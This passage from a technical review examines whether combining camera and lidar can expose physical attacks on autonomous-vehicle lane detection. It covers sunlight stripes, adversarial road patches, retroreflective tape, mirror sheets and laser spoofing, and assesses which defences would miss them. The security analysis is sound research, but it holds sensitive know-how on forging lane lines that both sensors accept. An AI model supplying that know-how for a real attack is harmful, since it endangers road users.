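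They then fed the dense images to LaneATT, the anchor-based lane detector that Sato and Chen had attacked with patches and drawn lines. It had been trained on a large set of daytime highway photographs, and the team retrained it on 1,300 of their own intensity images. Accuracy, the share of lane points in the right place, ranged from 93.3% to 96.1% depending on the light.

In *Cyclops*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) compared lidar intensity with camera images by training three copies of LaneATT in the same way: one on camera images, one on dense intensity images, and one on intensity images that another network had coloured to look like photographs.

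| Input | Accuracy, bright | Accuracy, near dark | F1, bright | F1, near dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 96.5% | 71.2% | 96.2% | 68.5% |
| Dense intensity | 96.1% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| Coloured intensity | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 94.7% |

The camera and the dense intensity images were almost equally accurate in bright light, but in near darkness the camera's accuracy fell by 25 points and the intensity images' accuracy fell by less than three. This is the clearest evidence so far that lidar intensity can contain nearly as much information about lane lines as a photograph.

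The two papers probably describe a single intensity test, though. Both used 1,300 training images and 200 test images, both report 93.3% to 96.1%, and their average error rates are almost identical. The 0.4-point difference in bright light is too small to mean anything with only 200 test images.

Conditions were also easier for the lidar than they would be in a car. The robot moved at 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, so it travelled less than a metre in the half second that five scans take. A car at 100 km/h travels 14 m in that time, so its scans are much harder to align. The near-dark scenes had almost no light, whereas a car has headlamps. In the main *Cyclops* dataset, all the dark scenes were in the test set. If the lane images followed the same split, the camera copy of LaneATT never trained on dark images, and training on them would probably have narrowed the gap.

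LaneATT received only an intensity image, but the network that filled the gaps in that image also used distances. It estimated the angle of each surface from the distances and corrected the brightness accordingly, so some information about the shape of the scene could have entered the image.

Filling gaps also carries a risk for a cross-check. The network estimates the brightness of places the laser did not hit, based on what roads usually look like. It might therefore continue a line across a gap where there is no paint, or smooth away a faint line that is there.

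### How much the networks depend on intensity

Lane lines that a network inferred mostly from kerbs or from where lanes usually run would be poor evidence of paint. Researchers usually check for this with an input ablation, in which they remove one kind of input, such as intensity, and measure how much worse the network performs.

The papers on K-Lane, LiSV-3DLane and Pandar128 do not test how much each lidar input contributes to detection. Paek and colleagues varied the depth of LLDN-GFC and the size of its patches, but always gave it height, intensity and reflectivity together. Zhao, Heng and colleagues added the parts of LiLaDet one by one, which raised F1 from 70.5% to 72.4%, but this measures the effect of the network's design, not its inputs.

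Some experiments changed the intensity without removing it. In Certad and colleagues' test, replacing raw intensity with calibrated reflectivity raised F1 by about four points. The effect was far larger in the Purdue test, where a network trained on one survey vehicle's data failed on another's until the team normalised the intensity. Normalisation didn't change the road's shape or lane layout, so the network must have depended heavily on intensity.

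The K-Lane results suggest that LLDN-GFC relies partly on the layout of the lanes. It still scored 75.9% when traffic blocked four or more lines, so some of its output there must have been based on something other than the paint. When the team examined the network's attention for a patch in which a vehicle hid the line, they found high weights on other patches with visible lane lines, and the network apparently inferred the hidden section from those.

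In a second example from Paek and colleagues, a strong light on part of the road caused their threshold method, but not LLDN-GFC, to report a false line. They attribute the difference to the network's use of the whole scene. This is a single example, and they do not explain how the light affected the lidar, which should be largely insensitive to other light sources. If their explanation is right, the network rejects bright areas that do not fit the layout of a road. This would offer little protection against an attacker, who would put a false line where a real one could plausibly be.

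The *Cyclops* results also suggest that learned expectations of how roads look contribute to accuracy. Colouring the intensity images raised accuracy in near darkness from 93.3% to 95.2%, although it added no new measurement. The colouring network had learned what roads normally look like from pairs of intensity images and photographs. However, LaneATT had first been trained on photographs, so coloured images may simply have suited it better.

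It is hard to judge whether LLDN-GFC relies on kerbs. It receives the height of each cell, so it could use a kerb to locate the edge of the road. Its scores in cities (81.7%) and on highways (82.5%) were nearly the same, which gives no sign that it needs kerbs, but highway barriers could serve the same purpose. Certad and colleagues' method is easier to assess because it removes kerbs before looking for lines.

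Paek and colleagues published their data and trained networks, so a direct test would take little work. A researcher could take K-Lane scans, replace the intensity and reflectivity of the painted points with values from the road beside them, and leave the heights unchanged. Any line that LLDN-GFC still detected would have to come from layout or height. For the reverse test, the researcher could add a bright strip to an empty stretch of road and count how often the network detected it as a lane line.

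Until someone does this, a cross-check should not treat a line from such a network as a measurement of paint. It could go back to the original points along the reported line and require that enough of them are brighter than the road on either side. SimpleLidarLane's classified cells could be used for a similar check. Its F1 score rose from 0.72 for the cells to 0.81 for the fitted lines on the same kind of grid, so the fitting step probably filled in parts of the line that the network had missed.

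### No deliberate false markings

None of these benchmarks lists deliberate false markings among its conditions. K-Lane's 13 categories cover road type, time of day, curves, merging lanes and blocked lines. LiSV-3DLane adds rain, heavy traffic and roadworks. Pandar128 describes its drives by road type, weather, traffic and roadworks.

Roadworks come closest to an attack because old white lines can remain next to temporary yellow ones, though both sets are real road markings. Three of Pandar128's 29 drives pass through roadworks. Its labels record the colour of each line but not which lines a driver should follow, and the paper gives no separate score for yellow lines or for roadworks.

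The false lines that these detectors report come from turn arrows, bright kerbs and odd patches of road, none of which were made to look like a lane line. Precision on such data does not predict how often a detector would mistake a strip of white tape or a printed line for a lane marking. The networks may be even more prone to this mistake than their scores suggest, because almost every long, bright, lane-shaped strip in their training data was a real lane line.

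## Whether an attacker's sticker, patch or projection appears in lidar

No published study seems to report the lidar intensity of a marking made to fool a lane detector. The studies of sticker, patch and sunlight attacks tested only cameras. The lidar results in the table below are therefore inferences from optics and from lidar tests of similar materials, and they assume a dry road.

| Case | In the camera image | Near-infrared reflectance | In lidar intensity |
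|---|---|---|---|
| Projected light or stripe of sunlight | A bright line | Same as the road | Nothing; real lines still show |
| Dirty Road Patch, real line left bare | A line that bends away | Beads still work | The real line in its true place |
| Dirty Road Patch, real line covered and reprinted | A line that bends away | White print without beads | A faint line or a gap |
| Plain white sticker or paint | A line | High, but no retroreflection | A faint mark, mostly near the car |
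| Ordinary glossy white tape | A line | Probably high, but much of the light reflects forward | A faint mark or nothing |
| Dark covering over a real line | No line, or a dark strip | Very low to moderate, depending on the pigment | Real line lost; road or a faint strip in its place |
| Mirror-like strip | A strip that can look like water | High, but almost all forward | A gap with no points |

### Projected light and sunlight

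*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* models the brightness of a surface in a camera image as I = L · R, where L is the light falling on the surface (illumination) and R is the fraction the surface reflects (reflectance). A stripe of sunlight changes L but not R. A lidar measures the return of its own pulse, so a sunlit stripe should look the same in lidar data as the asphalt around it.

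Near-infrared light makes up 46% of solar energy at sea level, according to *Cool Pavements* (2024). The stripe therefore sends some steady background light into the lidar, but the receiver detects short pulses, so this light adds noise instead of imitating a return. In SWARCO's wind tunnel, glare and ambient light had no significant effect on the lidars. The only evidence that doesn't fit is a K-Lane example in which a strong light on the road led a threshold method to report a false line. The paper does not explain why.

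In the closed-area test of the sunlight attack, the painted lines remained on the ground. The Honda's camera system first detected one sunlit stripe in place of a painted line, then the second stripe too, and steered the car between them into the barriers. A lidar on that car should have kept detecting the painted lines while they were in range.

An attacker can also project lines in infrared light, which people cannot see. In *Weaponizing Infrared Against Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Ju, Woo and colleagues (2025) shone infrared lasers onto a miniature track, and two camera-based detectors identified the projected lines as lanes. A lidar should not detect such a line if the laser's wavelength is outside the lidar receiver's band. At the lidar's wavelength, a steady beam could add enough noise to hide weak returns, but it wouldn't look like a reflected pulse. Lasers timed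 to match a lidar's pulses can create false points, but they are aimed at the sensor and leave no marking on the road.

### White stickers, paint and tape

White materials reflect near-infrared light well. *MOBA* (2025), the extended version of a 2026 conference paper by Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, lists approximate reflectances at 905 nm from optical databases and earlier research. Titanium dioxide, the usual pigment in white paint, scatters about 95% of the light that hits it, and paper scatters about 75%. The list has no entry for vinyl film or printing ink. For asphalt, *Cool Pavements* gives 5% when new and up to 15% when aged, but these are averages across the solar spectrum, and reflectance at 905 nm could differ.

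These figures don't account for the shallow angle at which a lidar beam meets the road, which dims a smooth matt sheet much more than rough asphalt. Without that effect, a white sticker would be 5 to 19 times as bright as the road and could easily pass for a lane line.

The next table estimates the effect for a lidar 1.8 m above the road. Each return is shown as a percentage of the return from a perfectly white matt target facing the beam at the same distance. The road values are based on Sørensen's R_L figures and on the assumption that texture has the same effect at every distance. That assumption is least certain close to the car.

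| Distance | Smooth white surface | Road |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 27–34% | 6–17% |
| 10 m | 14–17% | 6–17% |
| 20 m | 7–9% | 6–17% |
| 30 m | 4.5–6% | 6–17% |

By this estimate, a smooth white sticker stands out at 5 m, may stand out at 10 m, and is no brighter than the road at 30 m. Gloss would dim it further because, by the standard reflection formulas, smooth plastic with a refractive index of 1.5 reflects 39% of the beam forward at 10 m and 71% at 30 m before it reaches the white pigment.

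A thin sticker pressed into the texture of the road, or paint, would return more light because it would have raised parts that face the lidar. In the best case, it would regain the full factor of 5 to 19. Based on optics alone, a sticker could therefore appear anywhere from invisible to bright in lidar.

Measurements of real markings with few working beads are also mixed. In Germany, Biermeier and colleagues found that sprayed lines with an R_L of about 40 were less than 1.2 times as bright as the road, although wear and dirt may have dulled the paint as well as removed the beads. On the Indiana bike path, white tape gave a reading of 54 after it was painted over, compared with 135 for new tape. Brinster and colleagues report that painting over such tape destroys nearly all of its night-time reflectivity, so most of the 54 probably came from ordinary scattering by the paint.

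Asphalt gave a raw reading of only 11 on another of Purdue's survey lidars. If the two lidars use similar scales, paint with almost no retroreflection was several times as bright as asphalt. But a survey lidar scans a line from close by, where the beam is steep and white paint is most likely to stand out. A plain white sticker or fresh paint without beads would most likely appear as a faint line near the car that fades over the next 10 or 20 metres.

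Narrow stickers would be even harder for a lidar to detect. One of the best stripes Jing and colleagues found was 1 cm wide. With readings 0.2° apart, neighbouring lidar points are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 m, so the pulses could miss the stripe. A pulse that did hit it would usually also light up some of the asphalt beside it.

The results for lane-marking tape do not apply to ordinary tape, because the tape that Eckelmann and colleagues followed with lidar contained retroreflective elements, which household and packing tape lack.

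### Materials that look alike but reflect differently

Chaturvedi and colleagues compared materials that look similar but reflect laser light differently, as part of a study of backdoor attacks. In these attacks, an attacker slips altered examples into an object detector's training data so that the detector works normally until it encounters a particular object, called the trigger. Their trigger was a small "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window, which made the detector misjudge the car's size.

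The team made the sign from three materials and also printed paper versions to match their appearance. The table shows how often each version worked.

| Appearance | Real material | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| White (titanium dioxide paint) | 95.9% | 46.1% |
| Copper | 78.4% | 51.0% |
| Aluminium | 37.3% | 49.0% |

The painted white sign worked twice as often as the white paper one, and Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that looking alike is not enough.

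But these success rates are a poor guide to intensity. By the team's figures, paper reflects only about a fifth less light than titanium dioxide, which hardly seems enough to halve the success rate. The aluminium sign also did worse than its paper imitation. When the team trained a detector with random intensities for the trigger instead of realistic ones, the attack still worked 91.8% of the time. The exact brightness of the sign may therefore matter less than the study suggests.

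The signs also faced the lidar far more directly than a road marking would. The team compared materials at beam angles up to 80° from the perpendicular. For a lidar 1.8 m high, every beam that hits the road more than about 10 m ahead exceeds that angle.

An object's shape and angle can greatly affect the lidar intensity of its paint. In a small experiment, Sabiha, Guo and colleagues (2022, *Understanding the Effects of Paint Colors on LiDAR Point Cloud Intensities*) put the same metallic blue car paint on a flat piece of cardboard and on a traffic cone, both 20 feet (6 m) from an Ouster lidar. The average intensity was 983 on the cardboard and 115 on the cone. The metal flakes in the paint may explain some of this difference, since they reflect light like tiny mirrors and the cone's surface would turn many of them away from the sensor.

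### The Dirty Road Patch

If a Dirty Road Patch leaves the real lane lines uncovered, the glass beads in their paint still reflect laser light back to the sensor, so a lidar should show the lines in their true positions.

The harder case is a patch that covers the lane lines. In one set of simulations, Sato and colleagues used a patch 5.4 m wide and 70 m long. A US highway lane is about 3.7 m wide, so a patch this wide in the middle of the lane covers both lines. Drivers and cameras see the lines reprinted on the patch instead, but lidar detects only white print without beads.

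From a distance, the lidar would show two real lines that stop where the patch begins. Once the car was on the patch, the next uncovered paint in its lane could be up to 70 m ahead, but the lidar methods tested so far find lines reliably only within 30 to 40 m. A car at 45 mph (72 km/h) takes 3.5 seconds to cross the patch, and the attack needed only about 0.9 seconds on average, so the lidar could fail to detect both real lines for the whole attack.

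Some evidence of the true lane would remain. A rotating lidar also scans the road behind the car, where the lines are still uncovered for the first few seconds. On a road with several lanes, the outer lines of the neighbouring lanes would also be uncovered. A detector could use either to estimate where the hidden lines run, but it would be inferring their position from the road layout, not measuring the paint under the patch.

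The closest measurement to a covered line comes from the Indiana tape, where paint cut the reading by about half on the white line and nearly three-quarters on the yellow one. An opaque printed sheet would block the beads at least as well, so the brightness of a line printed on it would depend entirely on the print.

The ink therefore matters, because a line reprinted on a white sheet is an area without ink that looks like a line only because the ink around it is dark. Some inks that look dark to a camera may not be dark at 905 nm. According to Sun Chemical's *Improving LiDAR Signal Response from Dark Colors*, a pigment maker's product page, carbon black strongly absorbs near-infrared light, but other dark pigments transmit or reflect it.

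Two patches that look identical in a camera image could look quite different in lidar data, depending on their ink. If the ink is carbon black, a lidar could detect pale lines and stains on a dark sheet, at least close to the car. If the ink lets near-infrared light through, the whole sheet would appear about equally bright and the reprinted lines would not show up, though the sheet might still stand out from the asphalt as one large rectangle.

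### Dark coverings over a real line

A dark strip that matches the road hides a lane line from the camera and, if the strip is opaque, should also hide it in lidar intensity data.

A dark coating that lets near-infrared light through would probably have the same effect if it touched the beads. Most paint resins bend light about as much as glass does, so the beads would lose more of their focusing power than they do under a film of water. A transparent film lying loosely on top would leave air around the beads, so they could still focus light.

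Asphalt is already so dark that a black covering can hardly be much darker, but the covering may be brighter than the road at the laser's wavelength. In *Characterization of the Reflectivity of Various Black Materials*, Marshall, Williams and colleagues (2014) measured materials that astronomers use to block stray light. Black construction paper reflected too much light to be useful above 600 nm, and black permanent marker was suitable only for very blue light. Black anodised aluminium was quite reflective above 700 nm. Most modern light-blocking products stayed dark across the whole range.

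Paints vary just as much. *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, a report from the engineering society SAE, says that dark colours can absorb as much as 95% of a lidar's light. But when Sabiha and colleagues sprayed brown cardboard with jet black car paint, the average intensity fell by only 13%, from 696 to 605. Gloss and the angle of the board could have affected both readings, and they tested only one board at one distance.

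A covering like construction paper could therefore leave a faint strip in the lidar data where the camera image shows only road. The strip would lie exactly where the real line is, but it would come from the covering, not the paint underneath.

### Materials that remove the road from the scan

Some materials return so little light that the lidar records no point. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, used this effect in an attack they call Shadow Hack, which leaves a hole in the scan of the road. Some object detectors mistake the hole for the shadow of a car.

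The team laid three materials on asphalt and scanned them from 1 to 14 m away with five lidars, each 1.73 m above the ground. They calculated the removal rate as 1 − P_s/P_b, where P_s is the number of points on the material and P_b is the number on bare asphalt. The table gives averages over all distances unless otherwise noted.

| Lidar (wavelength) | Mirror sheet | Infrared-cut window film | Infrared-absorbing cloth |
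|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (905 nm) | 99.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Ouster OS0-64 (865 nm) | 98.3% | 97.2% | Under 10% at most distances |
| Ouster OS1-64 (865 nm) | 98.2% | 99.2% at 4 m, 93.3% at 10 m | Under 10% at most distances |
| Hesai QT128 (940 nm) | 96.5% | About 100% at 5–7 m, often under 50% elsewhere | Under 10% at most distances |
| RoboSense M1 (905 nm) | 99.0% | 88.5% | Low |

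The mirror sheet worked on every sensor because it reflects the beam forward, whatever its wavelength. At 13 m, the OS1-64 still recorded 16% of the usual points, which the team attributes to bumps in the handmade sheet. Water droplets also weaken the effect. In a camera image, the sheet can look like a puddle from a distance, so it is unlikely to pass for white paint. If it covered a real line, the camera and lidar would probably both miss the line.

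Window film usually lets visible light through, so a real line underneath could stay clear in the camera image while the lidar recorded a gap. That gap would not mean that the camera's line was false.

The cloth gives the clearest evidence that the result depends on the sensor. It removed nearly every point from the VLP-16's scan but very few from the scans of the two Ousters and the QT128. Wavelength can't fully explain the difference, because the M1 works at 905 nm, like the VLP-16, and the cloth did poorly against it too. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the VLP-16 has a less sensitive receiver or weaker pulses. An earlier paper, *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017), is consistent with this. It reports that another lidar gave better intensity readings from a black surface than the VLP-16 did.

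These removal rates count points, not their intensity. The cloth may have returned much less light than asphalt to the other sensors but still enough to register a point. A lane detector that uses intensity could then record a dark strip where an object detector recorded ordinary road.

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, had more success with near-infrared-absorbing material. They covered roadside objects with it, and the resulting gaps in the scan disrupted software that locates a car by matching lidar scans. They excluded the road surface from their targets, so their result does not show how the material would behave at the shallow angles at which a lidar beam hits a lane marking.

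Whether a marking shows up in lidar therefore depends on the sensor as well as the material. A sticker that doesn't show up in VLP-16 data could appear as a faint line in data from a more sensitive lidar on the same road.

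## Whether reflective material can forge a lane line in both sensors

A plain white sticker may look faint to a lidar because it has no glass beads. The tape that road authorities use for lane lines does have them, so a false line made of this tape could probably pass a cross-check. The argument runs as follows:

1. Road authorities mark genuine lanes with retroreflective tape.
2. Cameras and lidars both detect this tape.
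3. A lane detector receives the position and brightness of a line, but nothing that identifies who laid it.
4. A false line in the same tape should therefore appear in both the camera image and the lidar intensity.

Authorities use the tape, according to road manuals, and researchers have measured how well both sensors detect it. The claim about what a lane detector receives follows from how the software works. No published study seems to have tested the conclusion by trying a forged line on a lidar lane detector.

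### Genuine lines made of tape

Removable tape is not unusual on roads. TxDOT's *Preformed Tapes*, a page from the Texas road authority's manual, describes two kinds of tape. Permanent tape bonds to the road too firmly to pull off by hand and lasts at least a year. Temporary tape is thinner and has a foil back, and some of it peels off without leaving a trace. According to the US National Academies, paint and temporary tape are the markings that state agencies use most often in work zones. Markings in long-term work zones have to be retroreflective. MnDOT's *Wet reflective marking materials*, Minnesota's list of approved products, includes both permanent and removable tapes, including a removable one approved in May 2025.

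Lidar detects these tapes well. In Dresden, a lidar and a camera both followed a line of tape around a test track. In Indiana, Brinster and colleagues scanned temporary tape in a work zone on a city street and found it much brighter than the existing paint, even though temporary tape has fewer beads than permanent tape. On Interstate 74, an intensity threshold of 80 on a scale of 0 to 255 was enough to separate tape from other markings. Tape is harder to distinguish from paint by eye, and Brinster and colleagues write that doing so takes training even with a close-up photograph.

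Lidar lane detectors have used brightness from the start. *LiDAR-based HD Map Localization using Semantic Generalized ICP with Road Marking Detection* (2024) describes a team in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US race for driverless cars, that found painted lines by applying an intensity threshold to single scans. Certad and colleagues list several later methods that similarly apply fixed or adaptive thresholds. Newer networks such as LLDN-GFC add height and the layout of the whole scene, but neither these inputs nor brightness can show whether a road authority approved the line.

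### The missing test

The Dresden experiment nearly tests the conclusion, because the tape would have reflected light the same way if it had marked a false lane. But an attacker's line would usually appear alongside real ones, and the experiment did not measure which of two conflicting lines the software would follow.

Little security research has addressed whether reflective material can forge a lane line in both sensors. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) reviews 19 physical attacks on lidar perception, but its subject is the detection of objects such as cars and pedestrians. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, concludes that attacks designed to exploit the combination of sensors are still relatively little studied.

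The prediction that reflective material can forge a lane line in both sensors is well supported, but no one has measured how often a lidar detector would accept the forged line as a lane boundary while real lines were in view.

### Drivers can see it too

Marking tape can't pass for dirt the way a Dirty Road Patch can. The standards organisation ASTM (2022) requires marking tape to be "readily visible when viewed with automobile headlights at night". The beads that strengthen the lidar return also reflect headlight beams back towards the driver, so a forger would find it hard to get one effect without the other. Every passing driver would see a false line made of tape, and some would presumably report it.

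This makes the attack less practical, but drivers can notice a line without suspecting it is fake. If even trained observers need a close look to tell tape from paint, a passing driver is unlikely to question the material. The line's direction might look wrong, but drivers near roadworks are used to rerouted lines.

The objection also holds only if someone is watching the road. In a car with lane centering, a supervising driver who notices the false line can take over. A driverless car has nobody to do that, and lidar has been most common on driverless cars.

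### A false line has to fit the road

In the simulated camera attacks, a short drawn line or a single stripe of sunlight was usually not enough to forge a lane.

Lidar lane detection has similar requirements. Certad and colleagues' threshold method discards any line with too few points, and LLDN-GFC apparently compares a possible line with the rest of the scene. Both methods would probably reject scattered pieces of tape, but they might accept a line with a plausible width and direction.

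Both sensors would still detect the real lines along with the false one, so the car would detect more lines than its lane should have. On an ordinary road, that is a good reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence of a false line in a work zone, where old and temporary lines often lie side by side.

### Is it too bright to be real?

An upper limit on brightness strict enough to reject an attacker's tape would also reject good genuine markings. The attacker's tape might return much more light than the worn paint around it, but genuine tape can be bright too. Indiana, which has about 800 lane miles of tape, requires new white tape to have an R_L of at least 650 mcd/m²/lx, compared with 250 for new white paint.

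A strong return also doesn't mean that a line is new. The six-year-old white tape on the Indiana bike path was still about three-quarters as bright as new tape. *A Pavement Marking Inventory and Retroreflectivity Condition Assessment Method Using Mobile LiDAR* (Hou, Remache-Patino and Ai, 2025), which included five tape sites in its surveys of Massachusetts roads, found that tape starts out highly retroreflective and then deteriorates at a relatively stable rate.

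Road maintenance can cause a sudden change in intensity along a genuine line, which weakens what otherwise looks like a more promising warning sign. On Interstate 74, some of the tape laid in late 2022 failed to stick and left empty grooves, which crews filled with paint. On genuine lines, Brinster and colleagues recorded a clear jump in intensity where the markings changed from paint to tape, and another at the start of the work zone in West Lafayette.

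Height is no more useful. The permanent tapes in the Texas manual are about 0.8 to 2.3 mm (30 to 90 thousandths of an inch) thick, while the lidars on Purdue's survey vehicle measure distance only to within 2 or 3 cm, so a single point cannot show whether a line is paint, tape in a groove or tape on the surface.

Reflectors much stronger than lane-marking tape could be detectable from errors in the lidar's distance measurements. *MirrorDrift* (2026) cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which highly reflective objects changed both the distance and the intensity that a lidar measured. Tape made for lane lines should cause no more distortion than genuine lines do.

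### Retroreflective patches on traffic signs

The closest physical experiment with retroreflective material used traffic signs. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, made patches that match the sign's colour by day and shine in a car's headlights at night. The glare disrupts the camera software that identifies the sign.

The team photographed four retroreflective materials under headlights, reproduced their appearance in a 3D graphics program and let an optimiser search for effective patches. It minimised the average of

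C(X_night) − C(X_day)

over many lighting conditions and camera angles. C is the software's confidence in the correct sign, and X_night and X_day are the simulated images. A low value means that the software fails at night but still works by day. The search made a large difference. Patches of random size and position fooled the research models at most 24% of the time, while optimised ones reached 100% on most of them. One detector resisted, and the optimised patches made it miss a stop sign in 5% of cases or fewer.

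In driving tests at 5 km/h, the patches fooled two research models in at least 93.4% of frames from more than 35 m away. The paper's text gives the same minimum for every speed tested, but its results include rates of 87% to 89% for one model at 25 km/h.

The team also tested two production cars from 2024, with 20 runs per condition. A Toyota Yaris's recognition of a 30 km/h sign fell from 95% of runs to 40%, and a Nissan e-Note's fell from 90% to 25%. The paper reports attack success rates of 60% and 75%, which include the few failures that would have happened anyway.

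People also found signs with the patches almost as natural as unaltered ones. Fifty participants rated how unnatural the signs looked on a five-point scale. The average was 2.04 for signs with the patches, 1.81 for unaltered signs and at least 3.69 for signs with earlier kinds of patch.

These results show that retroreflective material can mislead camera systems in recent cars. They are weaker evidence about lane lines because the team used no lidar and the signs stood upright facing the car, whereas a lidar beam meets the road at a shallow angle. The patches also worked by disrupting recognition of a real sign, while a forged line would have to be detected as a lane marking where none exists.

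The disguise would not work well on the road either. By day, a camera would not detect a strip that matched the asphalt. A lidar supplies its own light, so if the strip retroreflected near-infrared light, then until dark the lidar would detect a line that the camera missed. To fool both sensors by day, a forger would need a strip that people could see.

Tsuruoka and colleagues propose a defence that uses two polarising filters, one on the headlight and one at right angles to it on the camera. Retroreflected light keeps its polarisation, so the camera's filter blocks it, while light scattered by an ordinary surface gets through. The defence stopped every attack on stop signs. On speed-limit signs, it stopped every attack on one model and cut the success rate on the other from 100% to 25%. It would help little with lane lines, because genuine and forged tape have the same beads and the filters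 would block retroreflected light from both.

### Deceiving camera and lidar together

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can hide obstacles from both sensors at once, although people often justify combining sensors on the grounds that an attacker can't fool them all at the same time. Cao, Wang and colleagues altered the shape of objects such as a traffic cone so that driving software would fail to detect them. This works on both sensors because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points.

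The team tested three types of object in 100 recorded driving scenes each, against software from two open-source driving systems, and more than 91% of the attacks succeeded. They then 3D-printed an object, and a real lidar system missed it in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, the object went undetected at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

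Later work has extended the idea. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2024 attack that used one object against camera, lidar and radar. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) reports a single object that weakens both camera-only detectors and those that combine camera and lidar.

All of these attacks depend on three-dimensional shape, and a lane line has almost none. Cao and colleagues remark that stickers barely affect lidar point clouds, which is true of the points' positions, the data that matter most for detecting obstacles. But a lane detector also uses intensity, which a flat retroreflective strip changes. For lane lines, these attacks therefore offer only the general lesson that a single physical object can defeat two sensors if it has a property that affects both.

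The attack most similar in logic to forging a lane line has only been simulated. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tried to make camera and lidar data both show an object that was not there. They took 400 scenes from KITTI, a standard collection of driving recordings, and added a false car to half and a false pedestrian to the other half, 20 to 40 m ahead. Each false object consisted of a patch in the camera image and a matching cluster of lidar points. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

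| False object | Detected | Success rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 83% | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan edited the recordings directly, so the 85.5% figure applies to an attacker who has already fooled both sensors perfectly and in sync. It also combines the effects of the image patch and the false lidar points. The false points may have caused most of the effect, because the detector was built around PointPillars, a network originally designed to find objects from lidar points alone.

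For lane lines, the experiment supports the idea that software accepts false data when it resembles real data in both sensors, but it provides no estimate of how often a forged line would succeed. Using tape would be easier in one respect than the proposed attack, which needs two transmitters synchronised to within tens of milliseconds. A strip of tape lies in one place, so the camera and the lidar would detect it in the same position without any synchronised transmitters.

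### Laser points that need no tape

An attacker could also try to forge the lidar evidence for a line by firing laser pulses into the sensor. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that an ordinary lidar cannot distinguish an outside pulse from an echo if the pulse arrives while the receiver is open. To draw a lane line this way, the attacker would have to keep hitting a moving sensor, place the points along the road, give them a believable intensity, and supply a line for the camera at the same time.

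Newer sensors make it harder to inject false points by randomising the timing of their pulses or giving them a signature. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which injects points to confuse a vehicle about its position, assumes that the attacker knows the lidar's scan pattern, so it may work poorly against such sensors. The protection may be incomplete, since the paper on the secure lidar chip reports that some adaptive attacks still get past timing signatures. That chip varies random parameters from shot to shot so that the sensor uses only echoes of its own laser.

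None of these measures would detect a lane line forged with tape, because the tape returns a genuine echo of the sensor's own pulse.

### Comparing the line with a map

A stored map is the most direct check, because it records where the road authority's lines are supposed to be, which the sensors cannot measure. If a line appears in both sensors' data but not on the map, that is a reason for the car to slow down or prompt the driver to take over.

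Tsuruoka and colleagues reject maps as a defence for traffic signs because detailed maps are expensive, cover limited areas and miss temporary changes. The last problem applies to lane lines as well. US guidance summarised by the National Academies allows some temporary markings to stay for up to 14 days after crews lay the final road surface. A map updated once a month could miss such a line, and a check against that map would then reject a genuine marking.

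The car must also know its own position accurately enough to compare the lines it detects with those on the map. If it gets that position by matching lane markings to the map, a forged line could distort both the detected lines and the position estimate used to compare them.

A map could record each marking's material as well as its position. Brinster and colleagues want road agencies to use lidar to list which stretches have tape, so that crews don't paint over it. Hou and colleagues drafted a database format for markings across Massachusetts. With such a list, a car could flag a strip as bright as tape on a road listed as having only paint. This would be more informative than a general limit on brightness, but the list would need to include temporary tape and recent repairs.

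### Checking its shape and its brightness

Software can check the geometry of a new line without a map. It can test whether the line keeps a normal distance from its neighbours, runs parallel to the kerb and continues from a line the car was already following. It can also compare the line with the paths of other vehicles. A false line that steers a car out of its lane has to depart from the real layout somewhere, and these checks should work best at that point. They will also raise false alarms at exits, merges and roadworks, where genuine lines also depart from the usual layout.

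Brightness tests have worked against a different lidar attack, in which mirrors are placed beside the road (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, *MirrorGuard*, 2026). The mirror redirects the lidar's beam to a real object and back, so the sensor records a phantom copy of the object behind the mirror. As with tape, the returning light is the sensor's own, so pulse signatures do not help detect the attack.

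MirrorGuard looks for three signs of a mirror. The beams to a phantom all pass through one flat board, the board should block any direct view of what lies behind it, and the phantom is unusually dim because its light reflects off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a fraction ρ of the light, two reflections leave ρ². The software measures dimness with the ratio

κ = median reflectivity of the suspected phantom / median reflectivity of other surfaces at a similar distance

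In real recordings, phantoms were 14% to 17% as bright as their background. Across nine drives past a mirror at about 8 km/h, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were phantom points. It kept 99.99% of the other points and took 59 milliseconds per scan on average, fast enough for a lidar that turns ten times a second.

This detector would not detect a forged lane line. It first fits a plane to the ground and excludes the points on that plane, which would include the tape. It then searches for dim objects behind upright boards, whereas a forged line is bright, flat and located where the lidar measures it. Bouferroum and colleagues also mention an earlier detector that flags objects with a large share of bright returns. Applied to lane lines, a rule like that would flag fresh genuine tape as readily as forged tape.

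## How much agreement or disagreement between camera and lidar shows

A cross-check raises an alarm when the lane detected by the camera differs from the one detected by the lidar. Worn paint, water and missed dashes can cause this without an attack, so an alarm is evidence of an attack only if disagreement is more likely during an attack than on an ordinary road.

### Why most alarms would be false

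The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of a disagreement during an attack divided by its probability without one. Multiplying the earlier odds of an attack by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(disagreement | attack) / P(disagreement | no attack)

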